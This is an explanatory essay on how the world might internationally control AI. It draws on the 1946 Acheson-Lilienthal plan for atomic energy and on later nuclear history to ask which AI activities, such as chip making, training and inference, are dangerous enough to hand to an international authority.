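# Separating dangerous from safe AI activities for international control

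## How an AI system is made, and what international control could mean

International control of artificial intelligence (AI) would mean that a body acting for many countries either carries out some AI work itself or sets the terms on which others may do it. Companies in several countries share the many steps of making and using an AI system. Which of these steps would the international body have to carry out itself, and which could it leave to countries and companies?

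In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report, written by advisers to the US government, proposed that an international authority carry out the dangerous steps of atomic energy and leave the rest to others. Whether AI can be divided in a similar way depends on what its steps are and who performs them. The easiest way to see both is to follow one imagined model from the chip factory to its users.

### The steps from chip to user

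A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The model imagined here is general-purpose, meaning it can write, program and operate a computer, whereas a narrow AI might only play chess. The model learns from examples rather than following rules written by hand. This learning takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, so the developer first needs hardware.

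AI chips are processors designed to do many calculations at once. No single company makes one from start to finish. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and a few others design the chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply most of the fast memory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all the leading chips, and the finest etching requires machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. China's Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. It relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

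The chips go into data centres. The largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is a site at New Carlisle, Indiana, whose computing hardware could draw an estimated 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses it. Such arrangements are common. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Oracle. An authority that wanted to know about a training run could therefore ask the company using the hardware or the company that owns it, and it might be better to ask both.

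Data centres supply compute, or computing work. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

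Suppose the imagined model's training run is that size, and its developer rents 100,000 chips that each perform 5 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible round figure for a recent chip in actual use. Together the chips perform 5 × 10^19 operations a second, so the run's 5 × 10^26 operations take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. With 200,000 chips, the same number of operations would take 58 days. A rule based on total FLOP would treat the two runs alike, but a rule based on the number of chips in one place would treat them differently.

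The first and usually the largest part of this arithmetic is pre-training. Developers collect and clean a vast body of text, images and other material, which the model then works through. With text, the model predicts the next word or fragment of a word. An algorithm compares the prediction with what actually comes next, then adjusts the model's weights to make similar predictions slightly more accurate. The weights are the many numbers that set how strongly each small part of the model acts on another. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Few companies can afford it at the largest scale, and the best-known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI.

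Pre-training produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers make the model useful by training it further on chosen examples of good answers or by applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts, such as code that passes its tests. Bengio and colleagues describe this stage as requiring only moderate compute. They also report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when in use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and larger initial training runs. This is a problem for any plan that relies on monitoring a single large training run. Post-training can also be done by a different company from the one that did the pre-training.

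Once training stops, the model is a file. If the imagined model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone may download. Before a model's weights are published, it is possible in principle to list the companies that perform each step for that model, but no such list exists after publication.

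In the last step, deployment, the developer connects the model to a chat window, filters that block harmful requests, and tools such as web access, then lets people use it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around models such as GPT-5. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI serves around a billion users, and that about half of its compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and development. Other firms build their own products on the same models. Developers also deploy models internally for their staff, and outsiders learn little about this use.

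Research continues throughout this sequence, as staff run experiments to find better ways of training. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to such work rather than to final training runs. The same chips can run experiments one week and serve customers the next, and a single data centre can host many jobs at once. By one Epoch AI estimate, the best-resourced AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

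### Four forms of control

An international authority could do the work itself. It might own the data centre where the largest models are pre-trained, employ the engineers, and offer countries and firms access to the finished models. There is a modest nuclear example in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps a bank of reactor fuel that member states can draw on if their ordinary supply fails. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites the fuel bank as a precedent for a body that would develop and distribute advanced AI. If only the authority may carry out an activity, anyone else found doing it has broken the rule, whatever their reasons.

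Under licensing, firms do the work but need permission first. With medicines, for example, a company develops the drug and a national regulator decides whether the company may sell it. The developer of the imagined model would submit its plans for approval before pre-training, or its test results before deployment. Before pre-training, the licensing body would have no model to test, so it would have to judge from the plans and from experience with earlier models. If it waited until just before deployment, it could test the model, but someone could already have stolen the weights.

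Under inspection, firms and states carry on with the work while outsiders check that they keep to agreed rules. The usual example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025; NPT stands for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty) proposes a similar agency that would set standards for AI, monitor compliance and spread the benefits. In time, states might let its auditors into their data centres to run tests. But permitted and forbidden jobs may run on identical chips in the same hall, which would make it hard for an inspector to tell them apart.

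Finally, a ban forbids everyone from carrying out the activity. The Chemical Weapons Convention is one example, and an international body inspects compliance with it. For AI, *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states prohibit training above a compute threshold, measured in FLOP. They would move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that might make the threshold useless. Inference on existing systems would stay legal, on the grounds that those systems are not catastrophically dangerous.

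In practice the four forms depend on one another. A ban needs inspectors to check compliance, and an authority with a monopoly on large training runs would still need them to look for secret rivals. The inspectors' job depends on whether firms are allowed to carry out the activity. Where it is banned or reserved for the authority, inspectors need only establish whether it is happening somewhere it should not. Where it is lawful under a licence or agreed rules, finding it does not show a violation, so they have to examine how a firm is doing it and perhaps why. This is harder and more intrusive, especially when the firm has trade secrets to protect.

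States don't need to use the same form of control for every step. They could inspect chip factories, license the largest training runs, and place no controls on a hospital that adapts a small model to its X-ray images. The right step to control may also change over time. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that if someone has already trained a dangerous model, control has to shift to inference, and measures aimed at training become much less relevant. The regime in *The Closing Window* has the same weakness, because once catastrophically dangerous models exist, even the small clusters of chips that could run them would need monitoring.

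### Why some want control and others reject it

Advocates of control cite dangers that cross borders. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026 that people could use AI to develop biological weapons, and suggested that states begin with narrow agreements against such misuse. He also raised the loss of control, by which Bengio and colleagues mean AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. A country can regulate its own developers against both dangers and still suffer from a model trained abroad. It may also hesitate to regulate them, since Ho and colleagues argue that the geopolitical benefits of AI discourage states from adequate regulation while their rivals press ahead. At the Security Council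 meeting, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, raised a third danger, the concentration of power. International control could also concentrate power, because an authority that alone trained the strongest models would hold a great deal of it.

The US government opposes international regulation of AI. Speaking to the UN General Assembly the day before that meeting, Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and refused to stifle a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, who argued in June on economic grounds that governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction. China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight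 within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

Even mild proposals divide states. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, the resolution would confirm that the UN has a role in hosting talks between governments on civilian AI. That role is far more limited than inspecting data centres or running them. The UN's existing AI bodies are no closer to that kind of control. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue in 2025 to assess evidence and build agreement.

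Other critics doubt that AI could be controlled the way nuclear weapons are, even if states wanted it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and collected the standard objections to doing so. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, and private companies play a large part in developing it. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison still has value, because learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why, is itself useful.

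## How the 1946 report drew the line

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, US Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how the world might control atomic energy. The committee handed the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency; J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos; and three company executives, Chester Barnard, Charles Thomas and Harry Winne. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, the consultants recall that they started with very different views and expected only to list options. After seven weeks, all five agreed on a plan.

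Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, which are forms of an element that behave alike in chemical reactions but differ in weight. Less than 1% of it is uranium 235, the only one of the two that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The rest is uranium 238. One way to make bomb material is to enrich the uranium, meaning raise its share of uranium 235, which in 1946 took enormous plants like those at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The other is to run natural uranium in a reactor (then called a "pile"), where some of the uranium 238 turns into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium chemically, as the US Army did at Hanford, Washington. The same reactors give off heat that can drive a power station.

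### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants abandoned the scheme they began with, the obvious one in 1946, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. One reason was that making reactor fuel and making bombs involve much of the same work. An inspector at an enrichment plant would see the same machines in either case. The danger depends on where the product goes, which a country can change after the inspector has left.

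*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimates that closely supervising a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers, would take 300 inspectors. They would have to check people of every rank as well as instruments and accounts, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The host country would have to tolerate foreigners who had legal immunities and asked about industrial secrets. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone would. They also doubted that good scientists would take such a job, and compared the likely recruits to the squads that had enforced Prohibition. But the job required good scientists, because inspectors could not look for a machine if they had never heard of its working principle.

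Barnard and his co-authors gave even more weight to rivalry. A country that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a reason to start a secret programme, and the neighbour can reason the same way. Inspection would not calm these fears if every country could lawfully own a plutonium reactor, because each owner would already have most of what it needed for a bomb. The consultants thought that banning only the last step towards a bomb would even encourage evasion.

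Barnard (1948), in *Atomic Energy Control*, admits that he at first wanted to ban all work on atomic energy, including research. Lilienthal and Thomas talked him out of it by arguing that people would not go on supporting an authority that only prohibited things. Oppenheimer (1946), in *Atomic Explosives*, allowed that inspection might conceivably work if every country gave up uranium mining, but he doubted that anyone would have the skill or endurance for such a "dreary, sterile, and repressive job".

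The consultants also rejected the opposite extreme, in which an international body would run everything to do with atomic energy. They thought countries would find such a complete monopoly hard to live under, and that it would cause some of the same suspicion and deceit as mass inspection. A middle course was possible only if some of the work was harmless no matter who did it.

### What counted as dangerous

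*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls an activity dangerous if it offers a solution to one of the three major problems of making atomic weapons, either as it stands or after "subtle alterations". These problems are obtaining the raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium 235 in sufficient quality and quantity, and using them to make a weapon.

An activity counts as dangerous if it solves any one of the three problems. Uranium mining qualifies because it solves the problem of raw materials, even though many steps remain between the ore and a bomb. A reactor built to generate electricity also qualifies if its operators could get bomb material out of it by running it a little differently, whether or not they intend to. The consultants made an exception for quantities of material too small to matter for a weapon, and for plants that produce it too slowly to matter.

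The consultants considered an activity safe if, with a minimum of supervision, it was "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons", whatever its operators wanted. They sorted seven activities by this test. Two of the safe ones used denatured fuel, which is altered to make it a poor explosive.

| Activity | Class in 1946 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Using radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry | Safe | Tracers supply no bomb material |
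| Running small reactors on denatured fuel, for research and to make radioactive materials | Safe | They hold and produce too little bomb material to matter |
| Running large power reactors on denatured fuel | Safe, but "more marginal" | Turning the fuel into weapons is slow and conspicuous |
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Supplies the raw material |
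| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | Produces fissionable material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Dangerous | Produces fissionable material |
| Research and development in atomic explosives | Dangerous | Helps turn the material into a weapon |

"Dangerous" here means dangerous in the hands of countries or their citizens. The consultants expected plutonium reactors to become an important source of power, so they wanted to hand them to an international body rather than shut them down. They believed this would remove the rivalry that made the reactors so threatening.

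### The mine as a warning signal

The 1946 report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. Countries and firms would do the safe work, some of it under licence.

Most of the plan depends on changing what an inspector has to prove. If any country may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, finding an unfamiliar mine doesn't prove a violation. Inspectors would have to follow the ore through the refinery and the reactor, perhaps for years, to learn what it was for. If only the authority may mine uranium, the mine is itself the violation. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes it as a "red light", and nobody has to wait for evidence that its owners mean to misuse the ore. The same would hold for a plutonium reactor, even if its builders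 sincerely wanted it for electricity.

Such a signal is of little use if a bomb can be made without uranium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concedes that control would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. But uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and the consultants did not expect further discoveries to change this. Thorium cannot start a chain reaction by itself, but someone who already has a fair amount of uranium can use it to make more explosive material. The consultants therefore put thorium under control too, in case some uranium escaped control. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains that Oppenheimer preferred controlling uranium to relying on secrecy because without uranium, "no amount of knowledge could possibly make an atomic bomb".

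Rich deposits of uranium and thorium form only under special conditions, so the authority's surveyors could concentrate on limited areas. Because the metals also had few commercial uses in 1946, a ban on private mining would inconvenience few people, and anyone found mining them in secret would have few innocent explanations.

The later steps are hard to hide for other reasons. Barnard lists the huge quantities of material and electricity that bomb production consumes, the radioactivity it gives off, and the heat that plutonium reactors have to get rid of. By contrast, he says, even a small country could make biological weapons in small laboratories. Barnard and colleagues are not quite consistent about secrecy. They warn in one chapter that a country might conceal even a vast bomb programme, but write in another that a programme large enough to be a threat "should be impossible to hide".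 The second statement assumes that their plan is in force, so a violator would have to hide every step from the mine to the bomb, while the authority would need to find only one.

The authority would still need inspectors, but only raw materials would require inspection on a large scale. Elsewhere, its engineers would learn a good deal by visiting the reactors that used its fuel, which the fuel lease would give them the right to enter. The consultants suggested that if the authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it should take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the country concerned to grant access. They did not explain what would happen if the country refused.

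The authority also could not defend its plants against the country they stood in. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposes only a token guard. The main protection would come from spreading plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that if one nation seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs. A nation could still break the agreement, but it would gain less by doing so.

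### Denaturing and its limits

Denaturing fissionable material means mixing in another isotope of the same element so that the material still works as reactor fuel but does not readily serve as an explosive. The two isotopes have the same chemistry, so no ordinary chemical process can separate them. Uranium 238 denatures uranium 235. For plutonium, according to Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021), the consultants had in mind plutonium 240 and 242, which build up in a reactor run for power. These isotopes release stray neutrons that can set off a simple bomb too early.

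The technical details were secret when the report came out, and many readers thought denaturing was a complete solution. Time magazine called the passage about it the report's "heart & soul". On 9 April the State Department (1946) published a clarification by twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project, among them Oppenheimer and Thomas. They explained that denaturing could not provide adequate safety by itself, and that with some materials it would make a bomb much less effective but not impossible.

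A country would need plants like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller, to purify denatured material. The twelve scientists estimated that building them and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, or only some months if the plants already existed. They thought it unwise to count on even a year without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

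Most of the delay from denaturing is therefore the time it takes to build a separation plant. A country that has secretly built one beforehand avoids most of that delay. Denaturing helps only if the authority can find hidden enrichment plants, so it supplements the monopoly on enrichment but cannot replace it.

Oppenheimer made the same point more bluntly that May. He said the differences between reactor fuel and bomb material might keep a group of individuals from making a weapon, but for a country with its own atomic industry they were "a deterrent so slight as to constitute a most dangerous illusion". He also regretted the word "denaturing". A year later, in *Functions of the International Agency in Research and Development* (Oppenheimer, 1947), he told a UN committee that he did not know how useful denaturants would be, and that as far as he knew none of his American colleagues did either.

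### Half the power for the authority

Power reactors were the hardest case on the safe list. The consultants had in mind plants of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts that would only use up fuel, running on denatured fuel leased from the authority. The design would leave no room for extra uranium or thorium, which the reactor could turn into new bomb material, and might include iron or lead parts that the operators could not remove.

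That fuel would have to come from the authority's own reactors, which give off heat while they make plutonium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says that for each kilowatt from a safe reactor, dangerous reactors must generate roughly another. This is because a plutonium-producing reactor makes roughly one atom of plutonium for each atom it splits, and splitting that plutonium atom later releases about as much energy as the first split did.

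Countries could not rely on safe reactors alone, because those reactors depended on the authority's dangerous ones for fuel. If the world wanted 10 million kilowatts of atomic power, about 5 million would have to come from the authority's reactors. Countries and firms could supply the other 5 million with five reactors of the largest size or fifty of the smallest. If they wanted to add 2 million kilowatts of their own, the authority would have to add about 2 million as well.

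Countries had little to lose in 1946 by giving up half of the atomic energy industry, because it did not yet exist. Oppenheimer guessed that atomic energy would take thirty to fifty years to add substantially to the world's power supply. Barnard pointed out that electricity cost an average of three to five cents per kilowatt-hour and fuel made up only about half a cent of that, so even very cheap fuel would not lower the cost much. The benefits expected sooner were in medicine and research, and the plan left nearly all of that work open to everyone. The authority could also sell electricity from its reactors to the countries where they stood.

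Atomic power was too remote for countries to miss, but that also meant the promise of it would not win them over. Oppenheimer later conceded in *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1948) that its peaceful uses could make no direct appeal to hungry people in countries that the war had ruined.

### How much warning the plan would give

The consultants wanted other countries to have enough warning to act. The warning time depended on what the violator started with. They thought a country that diverted the fuel of one safe power reactor might take two or three years to make a small number of weapons. It would have to shut the reactor down, clean the fuel of radioactive waste, remove the denaturant and build plants for making weapons. A country that seized the authority's plants could move faster, but it would still need a year or more to make enough weapons to significantly influence a war.

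These figures measure different things. A handful of bombs is a much lower threshold than an arsenal that could affect the outcome of a war, so a country might be able to threaten its neighbours well before the year ended. The estimate for a seizure also assumes that the authority has kept its stockpiles small and, as far as practicable, denatured.

Whether a year is enough depends on how serious the threat is. The consultants believed that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that an aggressor would use them by surprise, so they asked for strict controls. Nuclear Policy 101 argues that they exaggerated the threat, because striking first does not guarantee victory if the victim can strike back. If so, a looser plan might have been good enough, and perhaps easier for the Soviet Union to accept. But a victim can strike back only if it has atomic weapons of its own, and the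 plan was meant to leave no country with any.

### Research and the moving line

The authority would do research as well as run plants. This would help it recruit, since good scientists would join a laboratory more readily than a police force. More importantly, the authority could not guard against methods it did not understand. Enrichment plants like those at Oak Ridge were easy to spot because they were huge and used enormous amounts of power. The consultants thought such plants would probably always be easy to spot, but added that "it is not a law of nature". If someone found a more compact method, the authority had to know about it first. It also had to study explosives, partly to learn whether denatured material was as safe as people hoped.

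Research on explosives was the hardest item on the dangerous list to police, because a physicist can do much of it on paper. Speaking to the UN committee, Oppenheimer departed from the American position on this. He saw little point in forbidding people to think about atomic explosives, and proposed to forbid only work that requires significant quantities of nuclear fuel. A competent authority could police that ban by tracking the fuel, but the theory of bomb design would remain open to everyone.

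The consultants wrote that the line between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed" and that no agency deserved confidence unless it could re-examine the line. They claimed only that controls on uranium and thorium had a reasonable prospect of working for the next decade or two. They expected that if other materials became dangerous later, adding them to a working system would be easier than setting up the system had been.

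*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* is less clear about who would move the line. The authority's charter could settle the obvious cases, but some activities fell in the middle, and new discoveries might make a safe activity dangerous after countries had invested in it. The report leaves open which of these decisions would need the approval of individual nations, which could go to a UN body such as the Security Council, and which the authority could make alone. The question mattered because moving the line could take an industry away from a country that had built it lawfully.

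### Five tests for a dangerous activity

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* lists six criteria for an international control plan. The plan must make enforcement manageable, give clear and early warning of danger, and leave each country reasonably secure if the plan fails. It must also promote the benefits of atomic energy, adapt to new dangers, and reduce rivalry through international action.

Those criteria apply to a whole plan, but deciding whether an international authority could take over a particular activity requires narrower tests. The five tests here summarize what had to be true of a dangerous activity for the 1946 plan to work, though the consultants never set them out in this form.

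- Defined by the act: inspectors can recognise a violation from what someone does, without judging the purpose. A uranium mine outside the authority is a violation even if its owners want only electricity.
- Unavoidable step: every practical route to the danger passes through the activity. In 1946 nobody could make an atomic bomb without uranium.
- Visible: outsiders can detect the activity when someone tries to hide it. Bomb production needed large plants and a great deal of power, and gave off heat and radioactivity.
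- Warning time: enough time passes between a detectable violation and a usable dangerous result for others to respond. The consultants' estimates ran from about one year to three.
- Useful remainder: valuable work stays open to countries and firms once the authority has taken the dangerous activities. In 1946 this meant most research, the medical uses and about half of any future atomic power.

Three of the five tests spell out the consultants' demand for clear and early danger signals. The requirement for an unavoidable step makes enforcement manageable, because inspectors can watch a few things closely instead of a whole economy. The requirement for a useful remainder comes from the consultants' wish to promote the benefits. The tests leave out whether countries would trust the authority and whether they would be secure if it collapsed, so an activity could pass all five and still be one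 that no government would give up.

Some activities on the dangerous list don't pass all five tests. Uranium mining does well on all of them, provided that surveyors can get into the country. Theoretical research on explosives fails the visibility test, which is why Oppenheimer wanted to tie the ban to nuclear fuel. Enrichment and plutonium production are each avoidable, because a country can make a bomb using the other route. The authority would therefore have had to control both and keep watching for a third.

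## What happened to the nuclear line after 1946

The United States took a revised version of the 1946 plan to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union refused it. No country ever handed its uranium mines to an international authority. Over the next quarter century, countries built a system in which they own their nuclear plants and international inspectors check them. The five consultants had considered and rejected an arrangement close to this one.

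### Two offers and a stalemate

President Truman picked the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Baruch made the plan more hawkish and friendlier to business. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted to stop any country from vetoing punishment in the Security Council. Acheson thought the fight over the veto missed the point, because if a great power broke the agreement, the others could go to war with it whatever the Council's rules were.

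Baruch also moved the line. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he gave uranium mining and refining to private industry, and the authority would only license or inspect this work. An unfamiliar mine would then no longer be a violation in itself.

Baruch wanted the plan to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress. He said Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

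Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that did not separate dangerous work from safe work. Countries would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, destroy any they had within three months, and punish violators under their own laws. The Security Council veto would stay. The plan would not have stopped a country from running its own enrichment plant, and only the United States had bombs to destroy. Historians think Moscow made the offer for propaganda and did not expect anyone to accept it.

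The scientists advising the UN commission made more progress. They found nothing in the known facts to suggest that control was technically impossible. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) adopts their conclusion that uranium and thorium were the only known raw materials for nuclear fuel, and that most stages of peaceful work were also stages of weapons work. The scientists were hopeful about safeguards on mining but worried more about plants making concentrated nuclear fuel, which could be used directly in bombs. These conclusions fit the consultants' list of dangerous activities fairly well.

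In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. According to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), the Security Council sent the question back to the commission in March 1947, the commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test.

### Why the talks failed

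Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. After August 1945, Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb too, because the United States had sent most of its army home and could not otherwise defend Europe. They also expected the American monopoly to last for years, so they did not much fear an arms race.

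Even willing governments would have struggled with the order of the steps, because whichever side disclosed or disarmed first would be exposed if the other backed out. Inspection was also risky for the Soviet Union. To reassure the United States, inspectors would have had to learn where the Soviet plants were, and the same information could have been used to bomb them. Some American generals were arguing for a preventive attack at the time.

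Most of these causes were problems with the bargain rather than the dividing line. Stalin would probably have refused a plan with a perfect line, and the commission's scientists had accepted uranium as the starting point. But the inspection problem does involve the line. Surveyors can get warning from a secret mine only if they can get near it, and the Soviet Union did not want foreign surveyors. Governments with something to hide, or with reason to fear an attack, will raise the same objection to any line that outsiders can check only from inside the country.

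Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing strong conclusions from the outcome of a single episode. Nobody tried the 1946 line, so its collapse at the UN doesn't show whether it would have worked. The later history of nuclear technology is better evidence.

### Uranium became ordinary

The American government, like the consultants, firmly believed that good uranium ore was scarce, and it secretly tried to buy up the world's high-grade deposits. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need a "revolution in extraction techniques" to exploit its poor ore quickly. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount, the Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American planners, who had underestimated how much good ore the Soviet Union could obtain.

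Uranium is about as common in the earth's crust as tin. Companies mine it in more than a dozen countries, sometimes as a by-product of gold or copper. Demand from power stations has created a large legal trade, and mines now produce more than 50,000 tonnes a year. Making enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb takes about 6 tonnes of natural uranium, roughly one eight-thousandth of that annual output.

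Nuclear weapons still require uranium or something made from it, so mining is still unavoidable. But a secret miner can now offer plenty of innocent explanations, and a ban on national mining would shut down a working industry. Modern inspectors give mines much less attention than the consultants intended. The IAEA's full inspection rules apply only once the uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich.

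### Enrichment plants shrank

The consultants wrongly expected enrichment plants to stay huge. The main diffusion plant at Oak Ridge filled a U-shaped building about half a mile long. In the 1950s engineers in the Soviet Union, including captured Germans and Austrians, developed a practical gas centrifuge. This tall, thin cylinder spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium 238 drift towards the wall. A pipe draws off the gas nearer the centre, which is a little richer in uranium 235, and feeds it to the next machine. Operators link hundreds or thousands of machines this way.

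Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. A diffusion plant uses around 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per unit, and a modern centrifuge about 50. Making enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes roughly 5,400 units. Doing that work over a year requires an average of about 1.5 megawatts with diffusion but only 31 kilowatts with modern centrifuges, about what twenty-five American homes use. Older centrifuges use more power, but still far less than diffusion. An outsider looking for large buildings, heat and heavy power lines could easily miss a centrifuge plant of this size.

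Centrifuges also cut the warning time, because much of the work of making bomb material is already done when uranium is ready for a power station. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium 238 for each atom of uranium 235. At 5% enrichment, typical of reactor fuel, 19 are left, and at 90%, a usual level for weapons, there is about one for every nine atoms of uranium 235. Removing the first 121 takes about three-quarters of the work of reaching weapons level. A country with a stock of reactor fuel and a lawful centrifuge plant can do the rest by sending the uranium through the same kind of machines again.

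This makes denaturing less effective for uranium, but still useful. Uranium below 20% enrichment is not a practical bomb material, so governments have converted many research reactors to run on it. Uranium 238 keeps reactor fuel from exploding, though a country with centrifuges can remove it. Zaidi and Dafoe are therefore too sweeping when they write that denaturing is not technically possible.

### Reactor-grade plutonium works in a bomb

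The case for denaturing is much weaker for plutonium. In 1962 the United States exploded a device at the Nevada Test Site that used reactor-grade plutonium, which has a high share of the isotope plutonium 240. The government disclosed this in 1977. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, the test succeeded with a yield of less than 20 kilotons, and the plutonium came from Britain. The department adds that its own weapons use plutonium with no more than 7% plutonium 240, because reactor-grade plutonium is more radioactive and makes bombs harder to design, build and store.

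Some experts doubt that the test settles the question. The government has never published the exact composition of the plutonium, and in 1962 the label "reactor-grade" covered anything above 7% plutonium-240. Today the label starts at 19%, and plutonium between 7% and 19% is called "fuel-grade". Bruno Pellaud, a former deputy head of the IAEA, cited an unnamed source who put the plutonium-240 content of the test material at only 12%.

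In *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium Used*, Jones (2013) argues that the plutonium in the test contained 20 to 23% plutonium 240. In 1957 the US weapons programme ordered plutonium with 20% plutonium 240 from the reactors at Hanford. The fuel kept rupturing during the long irradiation this required, and Hanford gave up after making about 10 kilograms at 15%, so the Americans would have had no reason to ask Britain for plutonium below that level. Britain had been testing fuel for its new power stations and could supply small amounts at 20 to 23%. A former head of theoretical work at Los Alamos also said the test used the highest plutonium 240 content available.

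The argument is circumstantial but hard to fault, and it makes Pellaud's figure look implausible. Jones concedes that fuel from current power reactors yields plutonium with an even higher share, equivalent to more than 30%, and that no country is known to have tested such plutonium. He replies that the United States bases its judgement on its whole record of tests and calculations rather than one explosion. He quotes the weapon designer Robert Selden, who in 1976 called the idea of denatured plutonium "fallacious". Oppenheimer had said much the same thirty years earlier, at least about countries with their own atomic industry.

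The main protection for the plutonium in power-station fuel is the intensely radioactive waste mixed with it. A large reactor produces over 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, but nobody can use it in a weapon until a reprocessing plant has separated it. The consultants classed plants that extract plutonium as dangerous, and nothing since has given a reason to change that.

### What the hydrogen bomb added

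The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in 1955. Such a weapon gets part of its energy by fusing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Deuterium occurs in ordinary water, and tritium can be made from lithium, a metal used in phone batteries. No authority could control water, so if these materials could explode by themselves, the 1946 line would have failed.

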